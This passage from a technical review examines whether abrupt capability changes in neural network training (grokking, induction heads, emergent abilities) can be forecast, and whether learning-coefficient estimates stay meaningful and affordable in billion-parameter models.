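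The evidence from human text is retrospective. Howe examined Pythia and two generations of OLMo, which are language model families with many published checkpoints. After 1.07 billion tokens, the Pythia models had a previous-token score of 0.37 but almost no advantage on repeated strings (0.022 nats). At the next checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion tokens, the advantage was 9.7 nats. Both OLMo generations also have a checkpoint with the precursor but not the capability. The precursor therefore comes first in real language models too, but the checkpoints are too far apart to test whether the event comes at 1.19 times the alarm time.

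### Predicting delayed generalisation

Much of the earlier work on forecasting concerns grokking, the delayed move from memorising to generalising. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 97. In one run, the network got nearly all its training sums right within 300 steps, but took about 7,000 steps to do the same on sums it had not seen. During that delay, its training accuracy would have looked the same if it were never going to generalise.

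Notsawo and colleagues found a possible early sign of grokking in the first 400 training steps. They used a Fourier transform to separate the slow and fast variations in the training loss, then measured the energy of the fast ones, which reflects how much the loss wobbles. Across many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, those with the characteristic wobble were broadly the ones in which the network had generalised by step 10,000. Large learning rates also increase the wobble without leading to grokking, so a strong wobble alone is not enough to predict it.

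This method predicts whether grokking will happen, but not when. That was enough for Notsawo and colleagues, who wanted to save computing time by abandoning settings early if they wouldn't lead to grokking. A developer who wants to pause a run before an abrupt change also needs to know when it will happen.

Whether an abrupt change appears to happen at all depends on how long the run lasts. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) held the overall size of a network's parameters at chosen levels and found that the delay before grokking grows exponentially with that size. At 30% above the size at which networks normally grok, the median network needed about 28,000 steps. An experimenter who stopped at 10,000 would have concluded that the network never generalises, and would have counted a correct early alarm as false. To avoid this error, Howe separates runs that ended too early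 from runs in which the capability cannot form.

Researchers have also tried to estimate when grokking will happen. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) assumes that weight decay gradually shrinks the parameters until the network moves from a large memorising solution to a smaller general one. The delay should then be proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the squared sizes of the two solutions, divided by the rate of shrinkage. Halving the rate would therefore double the delay. A prediction method based on this law estimated the delay from the moment of memorisation with an average error of 34.6% over 60 seeds. If the predicted delay were 10,000 steps, the network would typically grok some thousands of steps early or late.

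A different signal comes from the shape of the loss. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) updates the network on data batch A and then batch B, then restarts from the same parameters and updates it on B and then A. If the loss has no curvature, both orders lead to the same parameters. The distance between the two end points, adjusted for the size of the updates, is the commutator defect. The method raises an alarm when the defect exceeds both ten times its early value and a fixed minimum.

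Xu tested this on two synthetic tasks, translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions and tracking the depth of nested brackets. By the run-by-run figures, the alarm came before grokking in 26 of the 27 runs that grokked. In the slowest runs of both tasks, the lead was at least 95% of the time to grokking. That is much longer than Howe's 15%, but an alarm that always goes off near the start of training also has a long lead. Two command-translation runs that differed only in their seeds both had an alarm at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. In the bracket task, a run with an alarm at step 1,000 grokked at step 44,000, while one with an alarm at step 13,500 grokked at step 29,000.

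Xu's formula for the lead time has the same weakness. For command translation, the lead is 0.149 × t^1.18, where t is the step at which the network groks. If t is 10,000, the alarm should come at about step 2,200, and if t is 20,000, at about step 2,300. Someone who saw an alarm at step 2,200 could not tell whether the network would grok at step 10,000 or step 20,000. If t is more than about 39,000, the formula puts the alarm before training begins.

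Xu also reports no false positives in six control runs, but this means only that none of the controls grokked. A false alarm would be a control in which the signal rose and no grokking followed. In earlier experiments on modular arithmetic, Xu saw curvature grow by 30 to 50 times in controls that never grokked, well over the tenfold growth that is part of the alarm criterion. The signal may show that a network is in a state where grokking is possible, but a developer could not use it to predict when grokking will happen.

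### Signals that need no theory of the capability

Like the LLC, spectral signals, which summarise a large matrix by its eigenvalues or singular values, can be used without knowing a precursor in advance. In *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2026), Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer propose one based on the idea of heat capacity in physics, which rises sharply when a material is about to change phase. According to Howe, they found precursors of abrupt changes in four settings but gave no lead times or false-alarm rates, and did not compare their signal with simpler ones.

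Xu's results suggest caution about signals of this type. Xu tracked how much of the movement of a network's parameters was along a single direction. In modular arithmetic and the bracket task, the movement began to spread over more directions before grokking. In command translation, it kept concentrating until after grokking, so a monitor that relied on the spread would have missed the event.

Howe tested a similar spectral signal on grokking and got a median lead of 34,200 steps. The signal then failed a confirmation test planned in advance. It went off in new runs where the network could not generalise, and it was responding mostly to the intervention Howe had used to speed up or delay grokking. An LLC monitor could fail in the same way, because changing the data alone can change the LLC.

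The wider grokking study, which covered 466 runs, also shows that a forecaster can fail when training changes. A forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay. Howe applied it to runs in which an intervention kept the parameters at a size where ordinary networks never generalise. To avoid false alarms, the forecaster had learned not to issue warnings at that size, so it gave none when these networks did generalise. A simpler signal still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps of warning but was more prone to false alarms elsewhere. In a separate set of arithmetic runs, no forecaster could keep its false alarms to 5%, because stuck networks showed more signs of progress than networks about to succeed.

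### Predicting from the training settings

Aoyama and colleagues need no measurement from inside the network. Their formula for the step at which induction heads start to form is

steps ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of passages in a batch and C is the number of tokens in a passage. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, the heads should start to form after about 2,800 steps. Doubling the batch brings this forward to about 2,200. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, and the correlation between predicted and observed times was 0.986.

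Even with a correlation that high over such a wide range of settings, the formula can have a sizeable error in a single case. The Pythia models trained on batches of 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens each, for which the formula predicts that induction heads form after about 390 steps, or 820 million tokens. Howe found that the models' induction scores were still close to zero after 1.07 billion tokens, so the heads formed at least 30% later than predicted.

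Aoyama and colleagues can also predict whether induction heads will form at all. They trained 60 networks on text, controlling how often a pair of tokens had a chance to recur and how reliably it did. The networks divided clearly into those that formed induction heads and those that did not. When pairs had a chance to recur at a tenth of positions, the heads formed as long as the pairs did so at least 30% of the time. In principle, a developer could measure both figures in a dataset before training on it.

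The formula gives the same answer for every run with the same settings. This matters less for induction heads, because their timing varies little between seeds. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six configurations with three seeds each and found close agreement, and the latest of Howe's 30 networks took only 1.31 times as long as the earliest. A formula would be much less useful for a capability whose timing varied widely between runs with the same settings.

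### Do capabilities arrive at random?

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, argue that many capabilities are of that sort. They studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. Each test was a single prompt with one correct next token. For example, one prompt listed the digits 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, and the correct next token was 9. They looked for the first saved checkpoint at which the model's top prediction was correct.

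Models that differed only in their random seeds learned the same capability at widely different times, and some of the smaller ones never learned it. Larger models learned it earlier on average and more reliably. The probability that a model gave to the right token stayed very low, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next as the model learned particular attention patterns. To test whether these patterns were responsible, Baherwani and colleagues made some attention heads in the checkpoint just before the jump use their patterns from just after it. Changing up to 16 heads recovered most of the improvement, so nearly everything else the capability needed was already in place before the jump.

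Baherwani and colleagues' results are compatible with Howe's, although the titles of the two papers seem to contradict each other. "Random" here means that the seed affects when a capability appears, so nobody can predict the time from the model's size and settings. Howe starts from the same observation and looks inside each network during training to see how that run is going. This can work for the capabilities that Baherwani and colleagues studied only if something measurable changes before the attention patterns appear.

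Some of their results suggest that the warning might be short. For the digit prompt, the important heads went from nearly uniform attention to clear previous-token and copying patterns between one checkpoint and the next, so the precursor and the capability appeared to arrive together. But the checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart for most of training, and the researchers selected the heads that contributed most to the jump without looking for heads that had formed earlier.

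Synthetic experiments by Baherwani and colleagues raise the possibility that some abrupt changes have no detectable warning signs. In one task, a network reads 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more. Each output bit depends on whether the number of ones among three particular input bits is odd or even. There are 560 possible sets of three, and the network has to find the right one for each output. The loss drops each time the network learns another output and stays flat in between. Networks with different seeds learn the outputs in different orders and at different times. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right positions, the plateaus disappeared and the network learned almost at once. They suggest that each head searches for patterns independently, which would explain why networks with more heads learn faster.

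If that search is blind, the length of a plateau so far doesn't help predict when it will end, and a developer could at best know the average wait. But a flat loss doesn't prove that the search is blind. Howe cites work by Boaz Barak and others that found hidden progress in networks learning the same kind of odd-or-even problem. Researchers could use such progress as a warning if they knew what to measure.

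The ten-seed Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues used could help settle the question for human text. Howe dismissed public checkpoints as a test of forecasts for individual seeds because the Pythia models in that paper have only one run per configuration, but the ten-seed models do not have that limitation. Induction forms too early for their checkpoints to capture, so the test would need a later capability, and someone would first have to identify its precursor. If the capability arrived at step 20,000 and its precursor formed 84% of the way there, the precursor would be visible in the checkpoints at steps 17,000, 18,000 and 19,000.

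## Do abrupt changes still occur in large models that learn many things at once?

Researchers have found abrupt changes in models that learn many things at once, but mostly in narrow skills, such as predicting a particular word. The average loss of these models still falls smoothly because the sudden gains happen at different times. Researchers don't yet know whether broad behaviours, such as deceiving a user, also appear abruptly, and there is a serious argument that they will not.

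### How sudden gains add up to a smooth curve

Suppose a model learns 1,000 skills over a run of 100,000 steps, starting each one at a random time. Each skill takes 1,000 steps to learn, which is 1% of the run, and lowers the average loss by 0.002. Together, the skills lower the loss by 2.

At any moment, the model is learning about 10 skills. Over a typical stretch of 1,000 steps, the loss falls by about 0.02, give or take 0.005. Halfway through the run, the model will have learned about 500 skills, give or take 16, so the loss will be within about 0.03 of a straight line from start to finish. Nobody could tell from the graph when the model learned any particular skill, even though each one went from absent to complete in a hundredth of the run. With 100,000 skills, each lowering the loss by a hundredth as much, the rate at which the loss falls would vary by only about 3% from one stretch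 to the next.

A skill shows up on the loss curve only if it lowers the loss much more than other skills do. For example, a skill that matters as much as 50 ordinary skills would lower the loss by 0.1 over 1,000 steps, while all the others together lowered it by 0.02. The loss would then briefly fall six times as fast as usual. Olsson and colleagues saw this kind of change, a bump in the loss curve, when induction heads formed.

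A developer would see the same smooth curve if each of the 1,000 skills took the entire run to learn. The average loss therefore can't show whether learning is abrupt, and researchers have to break it into smaller pieces. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how Chang and colleagues (2024) recorded the loss on each of a million tokens of unseen text during five training runs. The models learned frequent tokens earlier, and the loss on some tokens rose or fell suddenly at about the same points in different runs.

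### Jumps from one model size to the next

The best-known debate about sudden capabilities concerns finished models of different sizes. Wei and colleagues (2022) reported "emergent" abilities, which barely improve with size among smaller models and are abruptly much better in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that the scoring method created these jumps. An all-or-nothing score, such as the share of exactly right answers, gives no credit for nearly right ones.

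Simple arithmetic can reproduce the effect. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long, and a model has the same independent chance of getting each token right.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

Between the first two rows, the loss per token nearly halves while the all-or-nothing score stays close to zero. The score then jumps from 3% to 90%. Someone who had plotted the chance of getting each token right would have seen steady progress, and could have calculated that perfect answers would become more likely than not once that chance reached about 93%.

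This argument makes a jump easier to forecast, but the jump can still be harmful. A cyberattack with ten steps works only if every step works, so an all-or-nothing score may describe the danger better than the loss does.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that the choice of score explains some of the reported jumps but not all. Other researchers have since found sharp changes in continuous measures, in the loss on single examples and in the internal representations of networks during a single run. The survey still describes it as an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's mechanisms.

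Performance can jump between model sizes without jumping during training, and vice versa. A graph of performance against model size shows only finished models, not how quickly each one learned the task. Large models might learn a task gradually over the whole run while small ones never learn it, which would look like a jump with size. Or every model might learn each skill abruptly, with larger models learning more skills, and the average score would then rise smoothly with size. Baherwani and colleagues found that the random seed strongly affects when a model learns a capability, so if a graph has only one model per size, an apparent threshold can be due to chance.

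Comparing models of different sizes can help a developer decide what to test for before a large run begins. The survey describes a method by Snell and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned small models on a target task so that the ability would appear at a smaller scale. They measured how far that scale shifted as they added fine-tuning data. From small models alone, they could then predict whether the ability would have emerged in models trained with up to four times as much computation. But the method doesn't predict the training step at which the ability will appear, and it works only for a task that someone has already thought of.

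### Sudden learning on a continuous score

Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, tested both kinds of jump using the loss, a continuous measure. They trained each transformer on only one of ten textbook problems, including binary addition and multiplication, exploring a graph from a starting point, and finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum.

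For each problem, they set computing budgets from 10⁹ to 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations (10¹⁶ for multiplication). At each budget they tried many combinations of model size, batch size and learning rate, and kept the network with the lowest loss on new examples. This took 18,544 training runs. No network saw the same example twice, so none went through grokking.

On six of the ten problems, the best loss fell steeply after a wide range of budgets with slow or no improvement. In four of them, including addition, it was roughly constant and then dropped almost to zero. In the other two, multiplication and breadth-first search (a standard way of exploring a graph), it declined slowly first. The drops remained when the researchers fixed the model size and varied only the amount of data, and they also appeared within single training runs. All-or-nothing scoring can't explain these results, but whether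 a drop occurs can depend on the version of the problem. The largest-sum problem produced an abrupt drop only when the lists were longer than 16 numbers.

The networks were already computing parts of the answer while the loss was still nearly flat. In binary addition, one such part is the carry, the 1 that moves to the next place when adding 1 and 1. Naidu and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity. The probes could predict the carry before the loss began to drop. The researchers call such intermediate results quiet features because a network can learn them without any immediate improvement in its output.

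They tested whether the networks relied on a quiet feature by making the smallest change to the internal activity that left the probe unable to read that feature. Removing the carry this way lowered test accuracy by 41 percentage points with 16-bit numbers and by 75 points with 64-bit numbers. The results for other features were less regular. Removing the next bit of the first number made no difference at 16 bits, but lowered accuracy by 93 points at 32 bits and by only 6 at 64.

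The experiment covers several different problems and adds to the evidence that internal precursors exist. But the researchers knew what to look for because they knew the standard algorithm for each problem. Each network also had only one thing to learn, and the drops might be less sharp in a model learning thousands of other things with the same parameters.

### Splitting up the loss of a language model

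Kangaslahti and colleagues started from the opposite end, with networks that learn a mixture of skills, and tried to separate the skills without naming them in advance. An obvious first step is to group the examples whose loss falls at the same time. This fails when one prediction depends on several skills, because the loss on that example is then itself a sum of several steps. Their method, POLCA, therefore also splits the loss according to the direction in which the parameters move:

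1. At regular intervals in training, find the direction in parameter space along which the average loss curves most strongly, leaving out directions already chosen.
2. For each example and direction, multiply the slope of the example's loss by the distance the parameters moved along that direction between checkpoints, and add a correction for curvature. This gives the change in loss due to that movement.
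3. Add up these changes over training to get one curve for each example in each direction.
4. Within each direction, group the examples whose curves have similar shapes.

Suppose an example's loss has a slope of −2 along one direction and +1 along another, and the parameters move by 0.1 along both. Ignoring curvature, the first movement lowers the loss by 0.2 and the second raises it by 0.1. The loss falls by only 0.1 in total, so the example's ordinary loss curve understates the first change.

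The researchers first tried POLCA on a network with about 9 million parameters that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the output tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely recovered each digit's position in the answer, but not whether the digit needed a carry. At most about 51% of the digits in any of these groups needed a carry, compared with 97% in one of the groups found with POLCA.

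They then used a 40-million-parameter language model trained on about 115 million tokens of English Wikipedia. They chose 30 directions and removed four because the average loss along them had increased. Of the remaining 26, 22 had at least one group that the researchers could describe with simple grammatical patterns. One group consisted of predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The POLCA curves of some groups changed suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens was smooth.

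The evidence that these changes are abrupt is weaker than the evidence that the groups are meaningful. In the arithmetic experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues counted a hidden breakthrough whenever a group's curves reached their greatest acceleration, on average, after step 1,000, where the ordinary loss levels off. They found one in 35.5% of the POLCA groups, compared with 3.1% when they used random directions and none of the groups formed from the ordinary loss. The late bends are therefore not just a by-product of splitting up the loss. But every curve has a point of greatest acceleration, even one that bends gently, so these percentages measure when the curves bend, not how sharply. Readers have to judge the sharpness from the graphs, which show only a selection of groups for the language model.

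A sharp change along one direction might not matter to a developer if the model's predictions on the affected tokens improve smoothly, because a user would notice nothing sudden. The change could still help researchers find the parameters responsible for a skill, which is one purpose of the method.

POLCA is not yet suitable for monitoring a run. It discards directions along which the loss rose between the first and last checkpoints, so it can't be applied until the run is over. It also needs closely spaced checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of computation. The researchers expect both requirements to be obstacles in larger models, though they found that choosing directions with less computation lowered the quality of the carrying groups only slightly.

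### Following features from checkpoint to checkpoint

*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2026) compares a language model's internal features at different points in its training, instead of splitting the loss. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to something recognisable. One feature might detect that the subject of a sentence is an irregular plural noun, such as "children", which a model needs to know to choose "are" over "is".

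Features are difficult to match between checkpoints because the same feature can take a different form in each checkpoint. A crosscoder is a network that learns to reconstruct the activity of several checkpoints from one shared list of features, using only a few features at a time. The shared list lets researchers see which checkpoints contain each feature.

Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders on sets of three checkpoints from openly released models. They chose checkpoints between which the model's performance and internal representations had shifted significantly. They also introduced a measure, Relative Indirect Effects, that traces when in training each feature becomes causally important for a task. With these tools, they could detect features that appeared, persisted or disappeared.

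Three checkpoints are too few to show whether a feature appeared abruptly. A feature absent from the first and present in the second might have formed in a hundred steps or grown steadily over the whole interval. The researchers also looked at periods when the model was known to be changing, so their results don't show how common such changes are in the rest of training.

Crosscoders could still help a developer find out what has changed after an alarm, and Bayazit and colleagues describe the approach as scalable and independent of a model's architecture. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that features keep drifting after they form, which can produce false positives when researchers compare two models. An ability can also survive while the components that carry it out change, so a monitor that watches only one component could raise an alarm even though the model's abilities have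 stayed the same.

### The argument that dangerous behaviours form diffusely

A reader commenting on *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (Järviniemi, 2024) objected to using the theory to detect transitions. The reader expects the behaviours that matter for safety to involve a large share of a model's parameters, so models would learn them either gradually or through a huge number of tiny transitions of different sizes that average out into something messier. If this is right, there may be no clear stage for a detector to find, and methods that work on induction heads may fail on the behaviours developers most want to detect.

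The reader also questioned how abrupt the known changes are, and estimated that they all take more than about 5% of training on a logarithmic scale of steps. Consistent with this estimate, the step count doubled while Hoogland and colleagues' language model formed its induction heads, which is about 6% of the run on a logarithmic scale and 17% on an ordinary one. If the step count also doubled during a change late in a run, the change could last for half the run. Developers would then have time to notice it with ordinary tests and would have less need for a special detector.

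The reader preferred a simpler explanation than singular learning theory for the stages that do exist. Many abilities need several components, and each component is of little use until the others exist. A network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂ shows how this can produce a sudden improvement. Suppose the correct output equals the input, so the product w₁w₂ has to reach 1, and both weights start at 0.01. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so both grow slowly at first. If the loss is ½(1 − w₁w₂)² and training takes very small steps, the product takes about 3.5 units of time to reach 0.1, while the loss falls by only a fifth. In the next 2.2 units, the product rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and the loss falls to 1% of its starting value.

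The loss drops steeply under both explanations, so a developer who only wants to detect the change may not care which is correct. The explanation matters more when choosing what to measure. If abrupt changes come from components that depend on each other, tracking those components may work better than tracking the LLC, as it did in Howe's forecasts.

Defenders of the theory replied that researchers can measure individual parts of a model. A mathematician working with Timaeus accepted that there might be too many transitions, and said the group's response was its work on the refined LLC, which measures the LLC for part of a network. Another defender suggested that training on computer code and on *Harry Potter* fan fiction probably affects somewhat different parts of a model, so a theory of transitions should be able to treat them separately. This defender admitted having no strong argument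 that this was feasible.

Measuring the loss on selected data can reveal abrupt changes when a researcher knows which data to select. In the model with 1,000 skills, suppose a researcher finds a set of examples that depend on only five of them. The loss on those examples falls in five easily visible steps, each a fifth of the total drop. But to do this for a dangerous capability, the researcher needs examples that require it, and could use the same examples to test the capability directly.

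Averaging can hide abrupt changes in individual skills, but a monitor that followed one attention head at a time could also miss an abrupt change. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes controlled experiments by Singh and colleagues (2024) in which many heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour. The heads' contributions largely added together, and the sharp transition appeared only in the total.

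The best evidence against the diffuse view comes from narrow, easily described capabilities. Baherwani and colleagues traced most of the improvement in the jumps they studied to the attention patterns of at most 16 heads. The groups that POLCA found and the problems that Naidu and colleagues studied are also narrow. A broad behaviour probably draws on many narrow skills, and whether it arrives abruptly depends on how they combine.

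Suppose a behaviour depends on ten skills, and the model learns each one at a random time during the run. If each skill improves the behaviour a little, performance rises in ten small steps, and with hundreds of skills the rise would look smooth. If the behaviour needs all ten, it appears only when the model learns the last one. Halfway through the run, the model will have about half the skills, but the chance that it has all ten is 0.1%. Nine tenths of the way through, the chance is 35%. These figures match those in the table of ten-token answers because the arithmetic is the same.

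Dangerous behaviours could form through many small transitions that don't average out into gradual change. If a behaviour needs ten skills, a developer who was tracking all ten and had seen the model learn nine would know that the behaviour was one step away. Someone would first have to work out which ten skills the behaviour needs.

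## Can the learning coefficient be measured on a large model, and does it still mean the same thing?

Researchers can estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) of models with billions of parameters, and the computation would be manageable even on a frontier run. It is much less clear what the estimates mean at that size. When researchers compared LLC estimates with a circuit they had found by other means in a billion-parameter model, the standard sampler moved the weights so far that it was no longer measuring the trained network.

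### What one estimate costs

Hoogland and colleagues used 200 GPU-hours to estimate the LLC across all checkpoints of a language model with about 3 million parameters. That is a lot compared with training the model, but training a model that small takes so little computation that almost any measurement would look large beside it.

The number of tokens the sampler processes is a better guide to the computation required, because a sampling step needs the same calculation as a training step, one pass through the network and one gradient. Hoogland and colleagues used 20 chains of 200 steps, with batches of 100 passages. At 1,024 tokens per passage, one estimate with those settings takes about 410 million tokens. That is 0.004% of the training computation for a frontier run of 10 trillion tokens, and a hundred estimates would take 0.4%.

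Later work has used far fewer tokens. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated the LLC of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For models with a billion parameters or more, they ran 4 chains of 100 steps on batches of 32 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 26 million tokens. Each Pythia training step used 1,024 passages, so one estimate takes about as much computation as 12.5 training steps. Repeating it at all 154 published checkpoints would add about 1.3% to the computation used in training.

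One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an Nvidia H200 GPU. If the time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 500 GPU-hours, or three minutes on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs that shared the work perfectly. Sampling also takes more memory than training, but Timaeus found that the usual ways of spreading a model over many chips solve this. Its rule of thumb is that anyone who can train a model can also sample around it.

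These figures are for one estimate of the whole model, and measuring its parts separately would take far more compute. Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters, has 128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward blocks. At 26 million tokens each, one round of estimates for all 144 would take as much compute as 1,800 training steps. Most of the published checkpoints are only 1,000 steps apart, so monitoring at that spacing would take more compute than the training itself. Repeating the estimates on several kinds of text would multiply the compute again. A developer could follow only a few components, but would need some idea of which ones to choose.

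### Do larger models need longer chains?

The arithmetic holds only if chains don't have to get longer as models grow. In early 2025 Timaeus reported that the number of samples needed grows much more slowly than the number of parameters, and that a few hundred samples from a handful of chains often give consistent results. This is an observation from experience and doesn't follow from the theory. Timaeus had expected larger models to need longer chains, since they have more parameters to explore. Urdshals and colleagues used shorter chains for larger models, with 200 steps below a billion parameters and 100 above.

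However, a chain that always stops too early can give the same wrong answer every time. Urdshals and colleagues also shrank the step size as the models grew, from 0.001 for the smallest to 0.000003 for the largest. With plain SGLD and their spring stiffness of 300, a chain taking steps that small would need about 1,100 steps to spread out fully in directions where the loss is flat. After 100 steps, its variance there would be less than a tenth of the final value. Their chains may still have been long enough, because they used an adaptive sampler that rescales the steps for each parameter, but consistent results are weak evidence that a chain has settled.

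*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* provides direct evidence of unsettled chains in Pythia-1B. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) estimated the LLC of the model's individual components at every published checkpoint. In the last 60 steps of their chains, after the part that researchers normally discard, the average loss was still higher in the second half than in the first in 90.5% of cases.

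Choosing the settings for estimating the learning coefficient is another difficulty during a run. Changing them partway through would make earlier and later estimates incomparable, but fixed settings may stop suiting the network as it trains. Urdshals and colleagues kept the same settings for all checkpoints of a given model. They know that the temperature affects the estimates, but they assume it affects them all similarly enough for comparisons over training to be valid.

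### Compression as an independent check

Nobody knows the true LLC of a language model, so Urdshals and colleagues looked for something else that ought to rise with it. They chose the difficulty of compressing the model. Quantization, a common form of compression, saves memory by rounding every parameter to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values. If a solution has a low LLC, many nearby parameter settings do almost as well, and rounding should do little harm. For a model with d parameters and a small loss tolerance ε, they derive

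bits needed per parameter ≈ (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

where λ is the LLC. They then took Pythia models of different sizes at checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000, and found the smallest number of rounding values that kept the rise in loss below 0.5 nats. Checkpoints with a higher estimated LLC needed more values. Over a large part of training the points lay close to a straight line, which explained at least 98% of the variation.

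The fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because both quantities rise steadily during training. Urdshals and colleagues point out that their graphs look much the same when they plot the training step instead of the LLC, and any two quantities that rise smoothly together will lie close to a line over some range. They also left some checkpoints out of the fits. A stricter test would be to check whether a model becomes harder to compress when its LLC rises fastest.

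Other ways of disturbing the models gave mixed results. Replacing large matrices with products of smaller ones gave results that mostly agreed with the LLC, but those for the 6.9-billion-parameter model levelled off late in training. Adding random noise scaled to each parameter's size also gave results that agreed with the LLC. Noise of a fixed size gave a more complicated pattern, probably because the parameters change in size during training. Removing attention heads gave results too erratic to compare.

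The estimates were in the hundreds for models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which is too small to be believable. The LLC is roughly the number of extra bits needed to halve the loss tolerance, so a value of 500 for the largest model would mean one extra bit for every 14 million parameters. Urdshals and colleagues call such values unrealistic and say the estimates may be systematically biased.

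Their settings suggest one reason. The estimate is the average rise in loss multiplied by nβ, which they set to 30, so an LLC of 100 means that the sampled networks had a loss 3.3 nats higher than the checkpoint. On average, they gave the correct token about a 28th of the probability that the checkpoint gave it. Such a network has lost much of what it learned, and the rise in loss is over six times the one allowed in the compression test. The small models have the same problem to a lesser degree. The LLC of Hoogland and colleagues' language model rose by about 58 over training. At their temperature, this means that sampling raised the loss by 2.7 nats more at the end of training than at the start.

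Detecting stages depends more on the shape of the LLC curves than on their height. In the models with more than 70 million parameters, the LLC rose smoothly throughout the period studied, with few or no plateaus to serve as stage boundaries. This is what one would expect if a large model is always learning many things at once. But the earliest checkpoint came at step 2,000, after induction heads had formed in Pythia, so these curves can't show whether a large model's LLC would have reflected their formation, the best-known abrupt change.

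### Measuring the response to a change in the data

A single LLC for the whole model can't show what kind of data is responsible for a change. Susceptibilities, which Timaeus describes as a generalisation of the LLC, measure how parts of a model respond to small changes in its training data. Suppose a developer wanted to know how one attention head would react if the data contained slightly more computer code. The direct method would be to change the data, train again and compare. A standard result from statistical physics makes this unnecessary, because the response can be calculated from the random variation in a single set of samples:

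susceptibility = −nβ × covariance(X, loss on code − loss on ordinary data)

Here X is whatever the researcher measures about the head, such as how much the loss rises when the sampler moves only that head's parameters. If X tends to be high in the samples that do relatively well on code, the covariance is negative and the susceptibility is positive, so adding code should raise X. The researcher can reuse one set of samples for many kinds of data, since this only requires recording each sample's loss on each kind.

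*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to small language models. According to Ji and colleagues, *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) has since used it on a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training, to remove biases from its scores. That model has 9 billion parameters and is the largest in Ji and colleagues' account of this literature. For detecting stages, susceptibilities could trace a change to a particular head and kind of text. However, they depend on the same kind of sampling as the LLC, so if the samples come from damaged networks, the susceptibilities describe damaged networks too.

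### Fisher information and the LLC

Ji and colleagues wanted to check whether these geometric measurements agree with what a network actually does. They needed a mechanism they could identify without using geometry, so they chose bracket matching. After "( [ ] (", for example, if the next bracket is a closing one, it has to be ")" to match the most recent bracket that is still open. A simple algorithm solves the task by keeping a list of open brackets, so researchers know what a network ought to track at each position.

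Researchers removed or altered components of Pythia-1B and measured the effect on its predictions. From the results, they identified 26 of the 144 components as a circuit that encodes the brackets, tracks which are open, reads the type required and produces the answer. The evidence for the circuit is good. Removing the part of the internal activity that tracks open brackets lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random parts of the same size left it at about 60%.

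They then measured the Fisher information of each component, which describes how quickly a model's predictions change when its parameters move. For example, a model with one parameter, u, might give one token a probability of 0.5 + u and another a probability of 0.5 − u. Moving u from 0 to 0.1 changes the predictions by 0.020 nats, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of the difference between two sets of predictions. Moving u half as far changes them by 0.005 nats, a quarter as much. The KL divergence is therefore close to ½ × 4 × u², where 4 is the Fisher information.

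With many parameters, the Fisher information is a matrix that gives this curvature for every direction. It resembles the Hessian of the loss, but compares the network with its own predictions at the checkpoint instead of with the training data. Every checkpoint exactly minimizes this difference, even mid-training, which avoids one of the main theoretical objections to LLC estimates. One attention head in Pythia-1B has about 2.1 million parameters, so its Fisher matrix has over 4 trillion entries. Ji and colleagues estimate the matrix's properties by testing random directions, without writing it out.

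If the loss is a simple bowl, the LLC estimate depends only on these curvatures:

estimate = ½ × the sum over directions of sμ/(1 + sμ)

Here μ is the curvature in a direction, and s is nβ divided by the spring's stiffness, γ. For a network with two directions, whose curvatures are 10 and 0.1, the estimate changes with s as follows.

| s | Contribution of the steep direction | Contribution of the shallow direction | Estimate |
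|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00495 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.455 | 0.045 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.49995 | 0.495 | 0.995 |

When s is small, the estimate is proportional to the sum of the curvatures (the Fisher trace). When s is large, it is half the number of constrained directions, as the LLC is supposed to be. In this example, it levels off at 1. In Pythia-1B, it never leveled off. Between s = 10,000 and s = 1,000,000, the typical estimate grew about fourfold for every tenfold increase in s, and beyond that it grew even faster. The network has directions of every steepness, with no gap between those that matter and those that don't, so the LLC estimate depends on the researcher's choice of s.

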